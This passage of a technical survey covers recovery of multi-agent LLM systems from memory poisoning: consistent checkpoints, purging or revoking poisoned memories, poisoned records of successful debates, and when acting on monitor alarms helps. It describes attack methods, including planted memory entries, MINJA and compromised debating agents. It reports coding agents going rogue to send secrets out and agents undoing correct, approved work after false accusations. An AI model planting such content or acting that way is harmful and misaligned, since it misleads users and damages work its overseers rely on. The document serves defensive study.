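If the record of what each output depended on has gaps, a cautious system assumes that each output depended on everything in the agent's context at the time, so it discards every output produced with corrupted content in context. If it also cannot tell what was in each context, it has to discard everything after the earliest time the corruption could have entered, which brings a safe selective rollback closer to a restart.

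### Checkpoints across several agents

Even if a system identifies exactly when the corruption began, it may have no usable checkpoint from that moment, because agents can save their states at different times. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) calls a checkpoint causally consistent if, for every event in the agents' saved histories, it also includes the earlier events that led to it. For example, if the checker's saved state includes receiving the draft, the analyst's must include writing it.

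Suppose the analyst last saved its state after step 2 and the checker after step 6. Each state is valid on its own, but if the system restores both, the checker has approved a draft that the analyst has not yet written. When the analyst produces a new and correct draft, the checker may pass it without a review because its restored state already records an approval. Or it may object that the draft leaves out supplier A's lost certificate, and so reinfect the analyst.

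To avoid this, the system has to roll the checker back to before it received the draft. That may undo other messages the checker has sent, so the agents that received them have to go back too. In distributed computing this is called the domino effect, and at worst it takes every agent back to the start of the run. Saving all the agents together, when no message is in transit, prevents the domino effect but requires pausing all of them for each checkpoint. A consistent checkpoint can also contain infected agents, as the state of the supplier run after step 5 does, with two.

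An agent's context and its files can become inconsistent in the same way. Cline, a coding assistant, lets users restore the workspace, the task history or both, so a user can create a mismatch on purpose. AgentRewind did poorly when it restored the context but not the files, which suggests that a mismatch can be worse than not rolling back. In a shared workspace, a rollback can also undo too much. *ACRFence* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when agents resume from checkpoints, lists a reported fault in which the coding tool Cursor's undo function also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

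## How is poisoned memory cleaned?

Rolling back the conversations in the supplier run leaves the note "avoid supplier A" in shared memory. A later run that reads the note starts with clean contexts, so it has no corrupted conversation to roll back, and someone has to clean the memory itself. The amount to clean grows over time because agents and software keep generating new text from existing text.

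### Where the note goes

Suppose that nobody notices the note from step 7 for a month. By then the claim may be in several places:

| Where the claim is now | How it got there | Does deleting the original note remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | The store converted the note into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning | Only if the store also deletes the index entry |
| Monthly summary of supplier preferences | A model merged the note with accurate ones | No |
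| A planning agent's own notes | The agent read the note and wrote "shortlist B and C" | No |
| Record of the finished report | The system saved the run as a good example | No |

The planning agent's note is the hardest to find, since it mentions neither supplier A nor a certificate.

The same poisoned memory can be stored in different forms, depending on the memory system. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed one planted rule about sharing smart-home data through four systems. One appended the rule to a text file, another saved it as a database row with a vector, a third also linked the row to the names and topics it mentioned, and the last had a model add keywords and tags. Agents later retrieved and obeyed the rule in all four, so a cleaning tool written for one format could miss it in another.

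Deleting a poisoned memory may achieve little if the memories derived from it remain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly distilled new skills from its earlier work. Removing only the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. An idealised cleaner that could identify and remove every skill derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it.

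### Deleting by source

If every memory entry records its origin, the system can delete whatever came from an untrusted source, along with everything derived from it. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory operations that includes a source field. The accompanying recovery tool deletes entries from untrusted sources and quarantines entries from trusted sources if their text looks like an instruction. It can also delete low-confidence entries. An operator can preview the deletions, which are reversible by default.

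In the supplier run, a purge would miss the note if its source field named only the checker, a trusted agent, and not the poisoned page.

Munirathinam tested the approach on PurgeBench, a companion benchmark that plants 30 poisoned entries of five kinds and then applies a cleaning procedure. The result is a Recovery-Completeness score:

Recovery-Completeness = [2 × *E* × *U* / (*E* + *U*)] × *R*

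*E* is eradication, *U* is the useful memory retained, and *R* is resistance to re-emergence, all between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, which is close to the smaller of the two when they are far apart.

For example, suppose a memory holds 10 poisoned notes and 40 good ones. A cleaner deletes 8 of the poisoned notes and keeps 30 of the good ones, so *E* = 0.8 and *U* = 0.75. Their harmonic mean is 1.2/1.55, or 0.77. If some of the deleted content later returns, lowering *R* to 0.9, the final score is 0.70.

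Doing nothing keeps all the useful memory but eradicates none of the poison, so *E* = 0 and the score is 0. Wiping the store also scores 0, because it eradicates all the poison but leaves no useful memory (*U* = 0). An ordinary average of *E* and *U* would give each policy 0.5, making both look moderately effective.

Purging by source scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures, and completely removed four of the five kinds of poison. The exception was the "entangled" kind, in which a harmful directive is part of a legitimate entry from a trusted source. No automatic procedure removed any of these directives without also destroying the useful content. If the checker had written "avoid supplier A; supplier B delivers in four days", the system would lose the delivery time when it deleted the false claim. The recovery tool leaves such entries to a human reviewer.

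A set of content detectors scored only 0.036. They check for leaked secrets and the typical wording of injected instructions, but the planted entries were plausible false facts that resembled notes a purchasing team might write, such as "Avoid supplier A."

The score of 0.64 could describe quite different results. If the five kinds were equally common, the purge eradicated 80% of the poison. It would score 0.64 if it kept just over half of the useful memory and nothing came back, or if it kept all the useful memory but *R* was only 0.72. The benchmark is also small, and Munirathinam developed both the benchmark and the format that did best on it.

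### Revoking entries and rebuilding them

Deleting everything derived from a bad source also deletes good material that passed through the same step. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes a system that tries to rebuild that material. The system records the parents of every stored object. Once an operator names a suspicious source, the system follows these links forward and revokes every memory entry or summary derived from that source. It then reruns only the steps that wrote those entries, with the corrupted inputs removed or replaced by clean versions.

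Selective repair is sound only if clean inputs exist. When a step that writes to memory depends on corrupted material that the system cannot repair, the system instead rolls back to the checkpoint and reruns everything after it.

Uyar compared the methods on eight chains of tasks, using a deterministic program in place of a language model. An attacker planted an instruction in the first session, the agent gathered useful facts in the second, and then the recovery method ran. Two later sessions tested whether the attack still worked and whether the agent still had the facts. The memory was either a collection of separate notes or a rolling summary that the system rewrote.

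| Method | Attack still works, % | Useful facts retained, % | Model calls after detection, separate notes | Model calls after detection, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 100 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Deleting the source, resetting the memory, or revoking without replay | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Coarse rollback | 0 | 75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective revocation and replay | 0 | 75 | 9 | 17 |

Even runs with no recovery used 8 calls, presumably for the later sessions. If so, the repair itself took about one call with selective replay and nine with rollback. Revocation alone retained none of the useful facts, so the benefit came from rebuilding.

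With rolling summaries, the system resorted to rollback every time. Each version of a rolling summary mixes all its inputs and feeds into the next, so little clean material remains after a false claim enters. The monthly summary of supplier preferences would be easier to repair if the system rebuilt it from separate notes each time, because it could then delete the poisoned note and rewrite the summary. Step 7 looks harder to repair because the checker wrote its note from a corrupted draft, so the system would probably have to go back further and rerun the analyst's work too.

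Uyar also tried the method with a real model, Qwen2.5 14B, on two of the chains with separate notes. The attack persisted in all six runs without recovery and in none of the six with selective replay, which also kept the useful facts. In one chain, the system revoked four items and reran two writing steps, after which the agent stopped consulting a restricted file but still remembered a contractor's meal allowance. Similar live tests with rolling summaries were less stable.

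The method has a proof that the repaired memory no longer depends on the revoked sources. The proof assumes that all influence passes through recorded objects, that the record is complete, that the operator has named every true source of the corruption, and that a rerun with the same inputs gives the same output. The last assumption often fails for language models. The tests also assumed that the suspicious source was already known, although finding it may be the hardest part of a real incident.

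### Removing an entry to see what changes

When the provenance record is missing or incomplete, a system can look for the entries that cause the harm. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from a harmful event that someone has already noticed. The system removes one of the memories the agent retrieved, reruns the event and measures the change:

causal score = harm with the entry − harm without it

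Because these tests classify each result as either harmful or harmless, an entry scores 1 if removing it makes a harmful result harmless, and 0 if the result stays harmful. The system adds up these scores over all the harmful events to get the entry's causal score. It also calculates an anomaly score, which is higher for entries that contradict others on similar subjects. It then ranks the entries, giving the causal score a weight of 0.6 and the anomaly score 0.4, and deletes those at the top.

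The tests used MINJA, an attack that gets harmful entries into memory through ordinary queries. In question answering with GPT-4o, a fifth of the entries were poisoned and the attack succeeded 70% of the time. MemAudit reduced this to 0%, compared with 32% using only the causal score and 46% using only the anomaly score. In a simulated online shop, where the attack steered shoppers to a particular product, MemAudit reduced the success rate from 83.3% to 0%. Deleting the same number of entries at random did not help in either test.

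MemAudit fails abruptly as the share of poisoned entries rises. In question answering, it eliminated the attack on GPT-4o when 20% of entries were poisoned, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 60% of the time. In the shop, the change came between 15% and 24%. Poisoned entries that support one another no longer look anomalous, and the causal test also misses them because it removes one entry while the others remain. For example, if the step 7 note and the monthly summary both contain an instruction to avoid supplier A, the next report still leaves out supplier A when either one is removed, so both entries score 0. Tan and colleagues suggest rollback or a wider clean-up for memories this heavily poisoned.

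The results also depend heavily on the weights. In GPT-4o question answering, the attack success rate was zero with a causal weight of 0.6, but 34% with a weight of 0.4 and 29% with 0.8. An operator facing a new attack would not know the best weight in advance. The tests measured success on the attacked tasks and did not count how many harmless entries were deleted.

### Probing and gradual forgetting

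Causal tests need a harmful event to rerun, but a method called DREAM looks for poison without one. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bases the method loosely on how people forget unwanted memories. DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's vector and calculates a stability score based on how similar the noisy vector is to the original, whether it is still closer to the original than to the average entry, and how "coherent" it remains. It then flags as suspect any entry whose score is unusually low for that memory.

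DREAM doesn't delete suspects. Each entry has a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies its score in searches, and the weight of a suspect shrinks with each cycle of probing:

new weight = old weight × e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀ × (1 + *k* × suspicion) × (1 − usefulness)

The constants λ₀ and *k* set how fast entries are forgotten, and usefulness measures how much an entry has helped in past tasks. With λ₀ = 0.4 and *k* = 10, an entry with a suspicion of 0.5 and no record of usefulness falls from 1 to 0.09 in one cycle. With a usefulness of 0.9, the same entry falls only to 0.79. Stable, useful entries move back towards 1, so an entry flagged by mistake can recover.

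When GPT-5.4-mini agents answered questions about hospital records, DREAM reduced the success rate of a hidden-trigger attack from 100% to 2.1% and raised accuracy on ordinary questions from 70.8% to 85.0%. It reduced the success rate of another attack, MINJA, from 90.7% to 1.6%. In a group of agents that received malicious information, DREAM raised the task success rate from 70.7% to 93.0%. A language model that audited the memory did nearly as well, at 90.0%.

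It is less clear why DREAM works. The coherence term is calculated from the same similarity as the first term, so it adds no separate evidence about meaning. In the hospital test, using any one of the three terms alone kept attack success between 2.1% and 4.3%. Yet leaving out only the coherence term raised attack success to 77%, which is hard to explain if either of the other two terms is enough on its own.

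The method also assumes that only a small fraction of entries are malicious, and it does not directly test whether an entry is true. The note "Avoid supplier A" could have an ordinary vector. If several accepted reports had relied on it, the note might also earn a high usefulness score, making it less likely to be forgotten.

### What agents lose when they clean their own memory

MemSecBench tests memory poisoning from planting malicious content to repairing the memory. It has 310 cases from everyday life, office work, and code and science. Chen and colleagues ran them on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. In each case, an attacker's content reaches the agent during an ordinary task. The benchmark then runs two separate tests from the same poisoned memory. One gives the agent a later task that might trigger the harm, and the other asks it to repair its memory.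 The repair request is the same in every case and does not identify the malicious content.

| Stage | Cases that reach it, % | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The memory accepts a write | 91.1 | All cases |
| The malicious content persists | 84.2 | All cases |
| The agent recalls it later | 76.1 | All cases |
| It influences the agent | 53.7 | All cases |
| The full attack succeeds | 50.3 | All cases |
| Repair removes or neutralises it | 86.3 | Poisoned cases |
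| Repair preserves every required good memory | 62.5 | Poisoned cases |
| Repair does both | 56.1 | Poisoned cases |

The agent removed malicious content more often than it preserved good memories. In 30.2% of poisoned cases, it removed the malicious content but lost at least one good memory that the benchmark required it to keep. In only 6.4%, it kept the required memories but failed to remove the malicious content. Measuring removal alone would have given a success rate of 86%, although only 56% of repairs fully succeeded. The preservation test is strict, however, because losing one required memory counts the same as losing all of them.

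These agents did much better than those in *After the Attacker Leaves*, which never corrected a stored entry. A likely reason is that agents in MemSecBench are asked to repair their memory, whereas the earlier agents had to start a repair themselves.

The success of repair depended heavily on the software around the model. With the A-MEM memory system and the same three language models, full repair succeeded in 88% to 93% of poisoned cases on the agent platform OpenClaw, but in only 21% to 49% on another platform, Hermes. No memory system was safest everywhere. Each setup ran each case only once, and a language model judged most of the results. That judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with human judgements about 91% of the time, but it was also one of the models under test.

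### Revoked notes that agents still follow

Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid instead of deleting it. This preserves a history for audits and lets an operator restore an entry after a false alarm. Marking entries repairs poisoned memory only if searches skip the marked ones.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it. Two systems still returned both policies after the old one was marked as revoked: Graphiti in its default configuration, and mem0 with its usual filter switched off. Both ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario, perhaps because its wording was more absolute. Agents then chose the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

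There were no unsafe actions when the store left revoked entries out of the search results. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate of unsafe actions only to 37.2%, because the model received the text of both policies without the mark showing which was current. Zep, another of the systems, returns revoked entries without marking them as revoked, so the application cannot filter them by status.

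The memory systems often did not record that a policy had been revoked. When they received the policy change as ordinary text, three of them recorded none of the nine revocations, Graphiti recorded four, and Zep recorded six. So if a purchasing manager tells the agents that supplier A's certificate is valid, memory could end up with two contradictory notes that both appear current.

Shen and colleagues built a guard that compares search results and withholds the older of two conflicting entries. An early version guessed which was older from their order in the results. With one memory system, it hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. When the final version cannot tell which entry is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

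The 43.1% is not an attack success rate, because the revoked policies in these tests were the organisation's own. But the search did not depend on who wrote an entry, so a planted note marked as revoked could return in the same way.

### Poisoned records of successful teamwork

Some systems save the full record of a task that a group of agents solved correctly and show it to the agents when a similar task comes up. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) tests an attacker who controls one of three debating agents. The compromised agent helps the group reach the right answer but includes false guidance about a future question in its messages, so the system saves that guidance as part of the record of a correctly solved task.

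The table gives the share of questions on which the attack turned a right answer into the attacker's chosen wrong one. The agents used GPT-5.4 nano and a simple memory that stores complete records:

| What the attacker does | Reasoning questions (MMLU-Pro), % | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), % | Medical questions (MedMCQA), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the false claim directly in the debate | 3.6 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
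| Plants it in an earlier record, then is absent | 22.9 | 60.2 | 49.3 |
| Plants it, then cites the record in the debate | 32.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |

The same claim was far more persuasive as part of the group's history than as one agent's opinion. Removing the compromised agent before the later debate would therefore have left most of the attack's effect in place. In one medical case, an honest agent recognised the evidence for the right answer but followed the stored guidance.

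A more selective memory called G-Memory reduced the attack's success to between 22% and 40%. On the questions about misconceptions, a planted record then worked in 13.9% of cases when the attacker was absent, compared with 25.3% when the attacker made the claim directly. The attacker also had advantages that a real one might lack, such as knowing the questions and their order in advance.

Like PurgeBench's entangled entries, such records are difficult to clean because deleting the whole record also discards real experience, in this case a correct solution. Their source is the team, so a purge of untrusted sources would miss them unless the system recorded which agent contributed each statement. The attacker could also plant the claim in up to three records, and a causal test that removes one record at a time might then show no effect for any of them.

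Ahn and Chang added an agent to audit the records afterwards, and they counted an attack as a failure if the auditor flagged any of the tasks involved. With the simple memory, the attack still succeeded undetected on 15.7% of the reasoning questions, 45.8% of the misconceptions and 67.2% of the medical questions. An auditor can recheck a chain of reasoning, but the record of a debate may contain nothing to expose a false medical claim.

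## When does acting on an alarm do more good than harm?

Auditors that check records for poisoning will sometimes flag sound ones, and monitors that watch a run in progress will also raise false alarms. In the supplier run, a rollback at step 9 removes a false claim if the alarm is right. But if supplier A had in fact lost its certificate, the same rollback would discard a correct comparison, and the replay might produce a worse one. Whether a system should act depends on how often its alarms are right and how the repair affects both good and bad runs.

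### Runs rescued and runs spoiled

Suppose that a share *p* of runs fail without intervention. With a recovery rate *r* and a disruption rate *d*, a monitor that can intervene rescues *pr* of all runs and spoils (1 − *p*)*d*, so the success rate changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive only when

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

The same condition applies to a round of debate, and it rules out some interventions that look good. With *r* = 30% and *d* = 10%, debate helps only if the system fails on more than 25% of its tasks. A system that fails on 20% would lose 2 points, because debate would rescue 6% of all runs and spoil 8%.

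Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this condition on single agents making ordinary mistakes, with no attacker. They trained a small language model, which they call a critic, to predict during a run whether it would fail. When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

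The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen example from a failed run gets a higher risk score than one from a successful run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so 0.94 is very good. But AUROC measures only the ranking, and you can't tell from it where to set the threshold or what an intervention will do.

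The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed. The team tried both actions with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, which made four versions of the intervention.

| Tasks | Model | No intervention | Best of the four | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
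| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA (research and tool use) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the better interventions. The share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A run by Qwen-3-8B shows how this can happen. Asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent had the answer immediately. The critic intervened, so the agent began a search, which set off another intervention. The agent eventually ran out of steps without answering.

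The published recovery and disruption rates don't fully account for MiniMax's collapse from 64% to 38%. A fall that large means intervention spoiled at least 26/64, or 41%, of the successful runs, but Vasudev and colleagues report a disruption rate of 35% across HotPotQA and GAIA, where the model did even worse. They also count 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would nearly cancel out.

### The ALFWorld pilot

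Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *d* on 50 to 100 tasks before turning intervention on. In their own pilot, Qwen-3-8B attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failing runs and spoiled about 56% of the successful ones, so the threshold was

0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82%

The agent failed 89% of the time without help, so intervention should have been worthwhile despite its very high disruption rate of 56%. The expected gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points, and rollback actually gained 4.7.

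The close match is not evidence that the method works, because the rates and the gain came from the same runs. The figures are consistent with 150 runs (three per task) in which intervention rescued 16 of 134 failures and spoiled 9 of 16 successes. With only 16 successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent failed 94.2% of the time, and the pilot's rates would have predicted a gain of 8 points. The best intervention did produce a gain, but only of 2.8 points.

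### Was the critic really accurate?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that an agent's response to interruption matters more than the critic's accuracy. Part of their evidence is that changing the critic's threshold did not help. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 gave success rates between 43% and 54%, with no consistent trend, while the agent alone scored 57%. The differences between thresholds are probably mostly noise, since the 0.6 setting scored 51% in this test and 54.7% in the main results. Random interventions at the same rate as the critic's scored 49%, barely worse than the critic.

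These results also fit a simpler explanation, that the critic raised many false alarms in use. In one set of 100 questions, 58 runs would have succeeded without help, yet the system intervened three times in each of 78 runs. Only 42 runs would have failed, so at least 36 of the runs it interrupted would have succeeded. Even a critic that ranks runs well can do this if its threshold is badly set or if the running agents differ from the examples it was tested on.

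The team also estimated the effect of perfect alarms by intervening only in runs that failed without help. Rollback then raised success on HotPotQA modestly, by 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. For MiniMax, the result with perfect alarms was about 30 points better than with the critic's alarms. Better alarms can therefore prevent most of the harm, even though they don't improve the repair itself.

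Always choosing the better of two complete runs would have gained more, 6.7 to 11 points, because it leaves the original run intact. But choosing well is hard. When only one of the two runs succeeded, the critic picked it in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. After an attack, both runs might also have read the same poisoned page.

All the harm on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Waiting until after step 5 raised Qwen-3-8B's score from 51% to 53%. But on ALFWorld, waiting removed the benefit, and the agent did slightly worse with late rollbacks than with no intervention (4.3% versus 5.8%).

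### From whole systems to single alarms

The condition on *p* helps an operator decide whether to use a monitor at all. Once an alarm has sounded, the relevant number is alarm precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Call it π. Suppose that recovery repairs a corrupted run with probability *g* and spoils a clean one with probability *c*. Acting on an alarm then rescues π*g* runs on average and spoils (1 − π)*c*, so it is worthwhile when

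π > *c*/(*g* + *c*)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. With *g* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, it is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. The system would still break even if five out of six alarms were false, because a false alarm usually does no lasting damage.

The two rules are closely related. If each run has at most one alarm, the recovery rate *r* is *g* times the share of bad runs the detector flags, and the disruption rate *d* is *c* times the share of clean runs it flags. A detector that flags fewer clean runs therefore lowers *d* even if the repair stays the same.

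The value of *g* should include only repairs that the agents would not have made anyway. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studies how to predict whether an agent will correct an error by itself, since guidance is redundant if it will. A system that ignores self-correction will overestimate *g* and act on alarms that are too weak.

The rule also treats all failures as equally bad, but a successful attack may cost far more than a lost task. If the costs are *A* for the attack and *T* for the task, acting is worthwhile when

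π*gA* > (1 − π)*cT*

The break-even precision becomes *cT*/(*gA* + *cT*). If an attack does ten times as much harm as a lost task, it falls from 17% to about 2% in the example. This can justify acting on very weak alarms, but the decision then depends on *A*, which is usually hard to estimate.

### Why rare attacks produce weak alarms

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on both the detector and how common attacks are. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on coding agents that "go rogue" partway through a task, for example by sending secrets to an outside server. GPT-4o and Claude-3 generated the runs from descriptions of 127 kinds of incident. One detector used GPT-4.1-mini to judge each action before the agent carried it out. It flagged 95.4% of 108 rogue runs and 5.6% of 108 clean ones.

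Half of those test runs were rogue. In a larger set that the team designed to be more realistic, 8.1% were rogue, which would reduce precision to about 60%. The table applies the same detection rates to 100,000 runs, with *g* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1. The 1% and 0.1% rows are illustrative.

| Bad runs | Bad runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Precision | Net change in good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
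| 50% | 47,700 | 2,800 | 94% | +23,570 |
| 8.1% | 7,727 | 5,146 | 60% | +3,349 |
| 1% | 954 | 5,544 | 15% | −77 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5,594 | 1.7% | −512 |

When one run in a thousand is bad, recovery rescues about 48 runs and spoils 559. Recovery is then worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least about 12 times as much harm as a lost task (559/48). An attack that steals customer records might easily do that much harm, but one that adds a wrong sentence to a draft probably would not.

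In this situation, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few attacks. Another model, o4-mini, caught only 88% of the rogue runs but flagged just 0.9% of the clean ones. If one run in a thousand were bad, its precision would be about 9%, and an attack would need to do only twice as much harm as a lost task for recovery to break even. These figures are uncertain because the 0.9% comes from a single false alarm in 108 clean runs. The true rate could be around 5%, in which case o4-mini would be no more precise than GPT-4.1-mini.

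The figures for GPT-4.1-mini are also uncertain. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, half of them rogue, the same detector flagged 36.4% of the clean runs and caught about 62% of the rogue ones. Felicia and colleagues consider those results biased because the clean runs came from templates used during development, which they say made them unusually hard for this detector. But if a real deployment resembled that set and 8.1% of its runs were rogue, precision would be 13% rather than 60%, below the 17% needed to break even.

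A set of 847 fixed text patterns did much worse. It caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the clean ones. Because only 8.1% of runs were rogue, just 8.9% of the runs it flagged were rogue, so an alarm barely raised the probability that a run had gone wrong. On average, the alarm went off five steps before the agent did anything wrong, when a rollback would have had nothing to remove.

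These runs averaged about 13 steps. A monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer run. *Learn then Bet* (2026) addresses this problem by building false-alarm control into the monitor's training.

### How much precision different models need

The break-even precision also depends on the agent receiving the alarm. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) measured it for four fairly small models that solved mathematics problems and reported their confidence after each step. Theron cut off some solutions just after the first mistake and others while they were still correct, set the reported confidence to either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. The difference between the two settings estimates *g* for the mistaken solutions and *c* for the correct ones.

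In one version of the test, the prompt also told the model to recheck its work whenever its confidence in the solution so far fell below 50%. The break-even precisions were:

| Model | Low confidence alone, % | With the instruction to recheck, % |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 44.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 58.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 81.4 |

The most lenient figure, 20.5%, applies only to Phi-4 with the instruction to recheck. Low confidence raised its success rate on mistaken solutions from 3.5% to 38.5% and lowered its rate on correct ones from 90.3% to 81.2%. The drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.29) and came from only 18 partial solutions. If the true value of *c* is higher, so is the break-even precision.

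The test also placed the doubt exactly at the first mistake, whereas a real alarm may come later and point to the wrong place. The mistakes were also ordinary errors, not deliberate corruption. A model can often find an arithmetic slip by redoing the calculation, but it can't tell that a poisoned page's claim is false by rereading the page.

The precision an alarm needs depends on the model. Llama's success rate on correct partial solutions fell from 76.2% to 53.4% when it was told to recheck, so it often abandoned valid work. An alarm precision of 60% would be enough for Phi-4 and Qwen, barely enough for Llama, and too low for Mistral. So developers can't reuse one model's threshold for another, and upgrading an agent's model may require a new pilot even if the detector stays the same.

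### Checks with few false alarms

One way to get high precision is to check facts that the system can verify exactly. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared such checks with a statistical monitor that learns what healthy runs look like. The main checks recalculate the agent's stated total from the tool results it received and confirm that it made every tool call the task required.

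Out of 63 successful runs, the checks flagged none and the monitor flagged 11 (17%). The monitor caught 54% of the failures, the check on totals caught 60%, and both checks together caught 96%. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so he froze the checks and collected 120 more runs. In the new runs, the checks flagged none of the 64 successes and caught 93% of the failures.

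The monitor also worked poorly on a system it hadn't been trained on. After training on runs by a Qwen model, it flagged 75% of healthy runs by a Llama model doing the same kind of task. A false-alarm rate measured on one system may therefore be useless for predicting the rate on another.

For each flagged run, Dubey restored the state after the last step that gathered facts and let the agent continue. Retrying from there fixed 16% of the failures. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%, the only improvement over a plain retry that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Supplying the recalculated values fixed 36%. Overall, recovery fixed 25 of 57 failures and spoiled none of the 63 successes, raising the success rate from 52% to 73%.

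No runs were spoiled, so the observed disruption rate *d* and the threshold *d*/(*r* + *d*) are both zero, and intervention would help at any failure rate. But 63 runs are too few to rule out a disruption rate of almost 5%. With *r* at 44%, a disruption rate that high would put the threshold at about 10%, well above any likely rate of attack.

A third check tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce. There is stronger evidence that this check rarely raises false alarms, since it flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey corrupted the content the agent received, usually within one step. The system escalates these cases instead of retrying them, because a broken tool will probably return the same bad result.

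Exact checks cover only what someone can specify in advance, and an attacker can write content that passes them. In the supplier run, for example, the poisoned page is an ordinary web page, the searches all took place, and the delivery costs add up. Dubey acknowledges that a plausible but wrong value cannot be detected without an outside reference. For supplier A, that reference would be the body that issued the safety certificate.

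### Alarms as false accusations

Some systems respond to an alarm by telling the agent that something is wrong and letting it decide what to fix. A false alarm then amounts to a false accusation. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents react to false accusations in 365 tasks. In each task, the agent started with correct work and then received a message or file blaming that work for a later problem. The agent could find evidence supporting the work but not the facts that would settle whether it had caused the problem, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

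The 14 models damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% of runs. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, someone blamed an approved certificate setting for a fault on a secure website. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate was available and that removing the setting would disable the secure connection, but removed it anyway.

These rates give a rough estimate of *c* when a system asks an agent to repair its own work. If *g* were 0.5, the break-even precision would be 20% for the most resistant model and 55% for the least. Real alarms might do less harm, because agents can often check them. But an agent might trust a security alarm more than a colleague's complaint, and the accusations that appealed to authority did the most damage in these tests. An attacker could also send such accusations.

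Mao and colleagues tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four kinds of agent software:

| Safeguard | Runs with damaged work, % |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9 |
| An instruction to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2 |
| A block on irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms | 11.9 |
| The same block, but only when the agent seems to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence | 10.8 |

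All three greatly reduced the damage, but every accusation in the study was false, so a safeguard that stopped agents from ever changing finished work would have looked perfect. This matters because the break-even precision depends on *g* as well as *c*. With *g* = 0.5, cutting *c* from 0.42 to 0.13 would lower the break-even precision from 46% to 21%. But if the safeguard reduced *g* in the same proportion, the break-even precision would stay at 46%. That could happen, because the agent may have as little access to evidence that an accusation is true as to evidence that it is false.

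### What to do about a weak alarm

A weak alarm justifies delaying actions that are hard to reverse and looking for better evidence, but it usually doesn't justify discarding work. The table compares four responses at the 1.7% precision from the StepShield example. In the last row, *c* is the average damage rate without safeguards in Mao and colleagues' tests. All other values of *g* and *c* are invented.

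| Response | *g* | *c* | Break-even precision, % | Attack cost needed to justify it, in lost tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold emails and memory writes for a second check | 0.3 | 0.005 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Replay in a copy and compare before replacing the original | 0.4 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Roll back and replay | 0.5 | 0.1 | 17 | 12 |
| Tell the agent to fix its own work | 0.5 | 0.42 | 46 | 49 |

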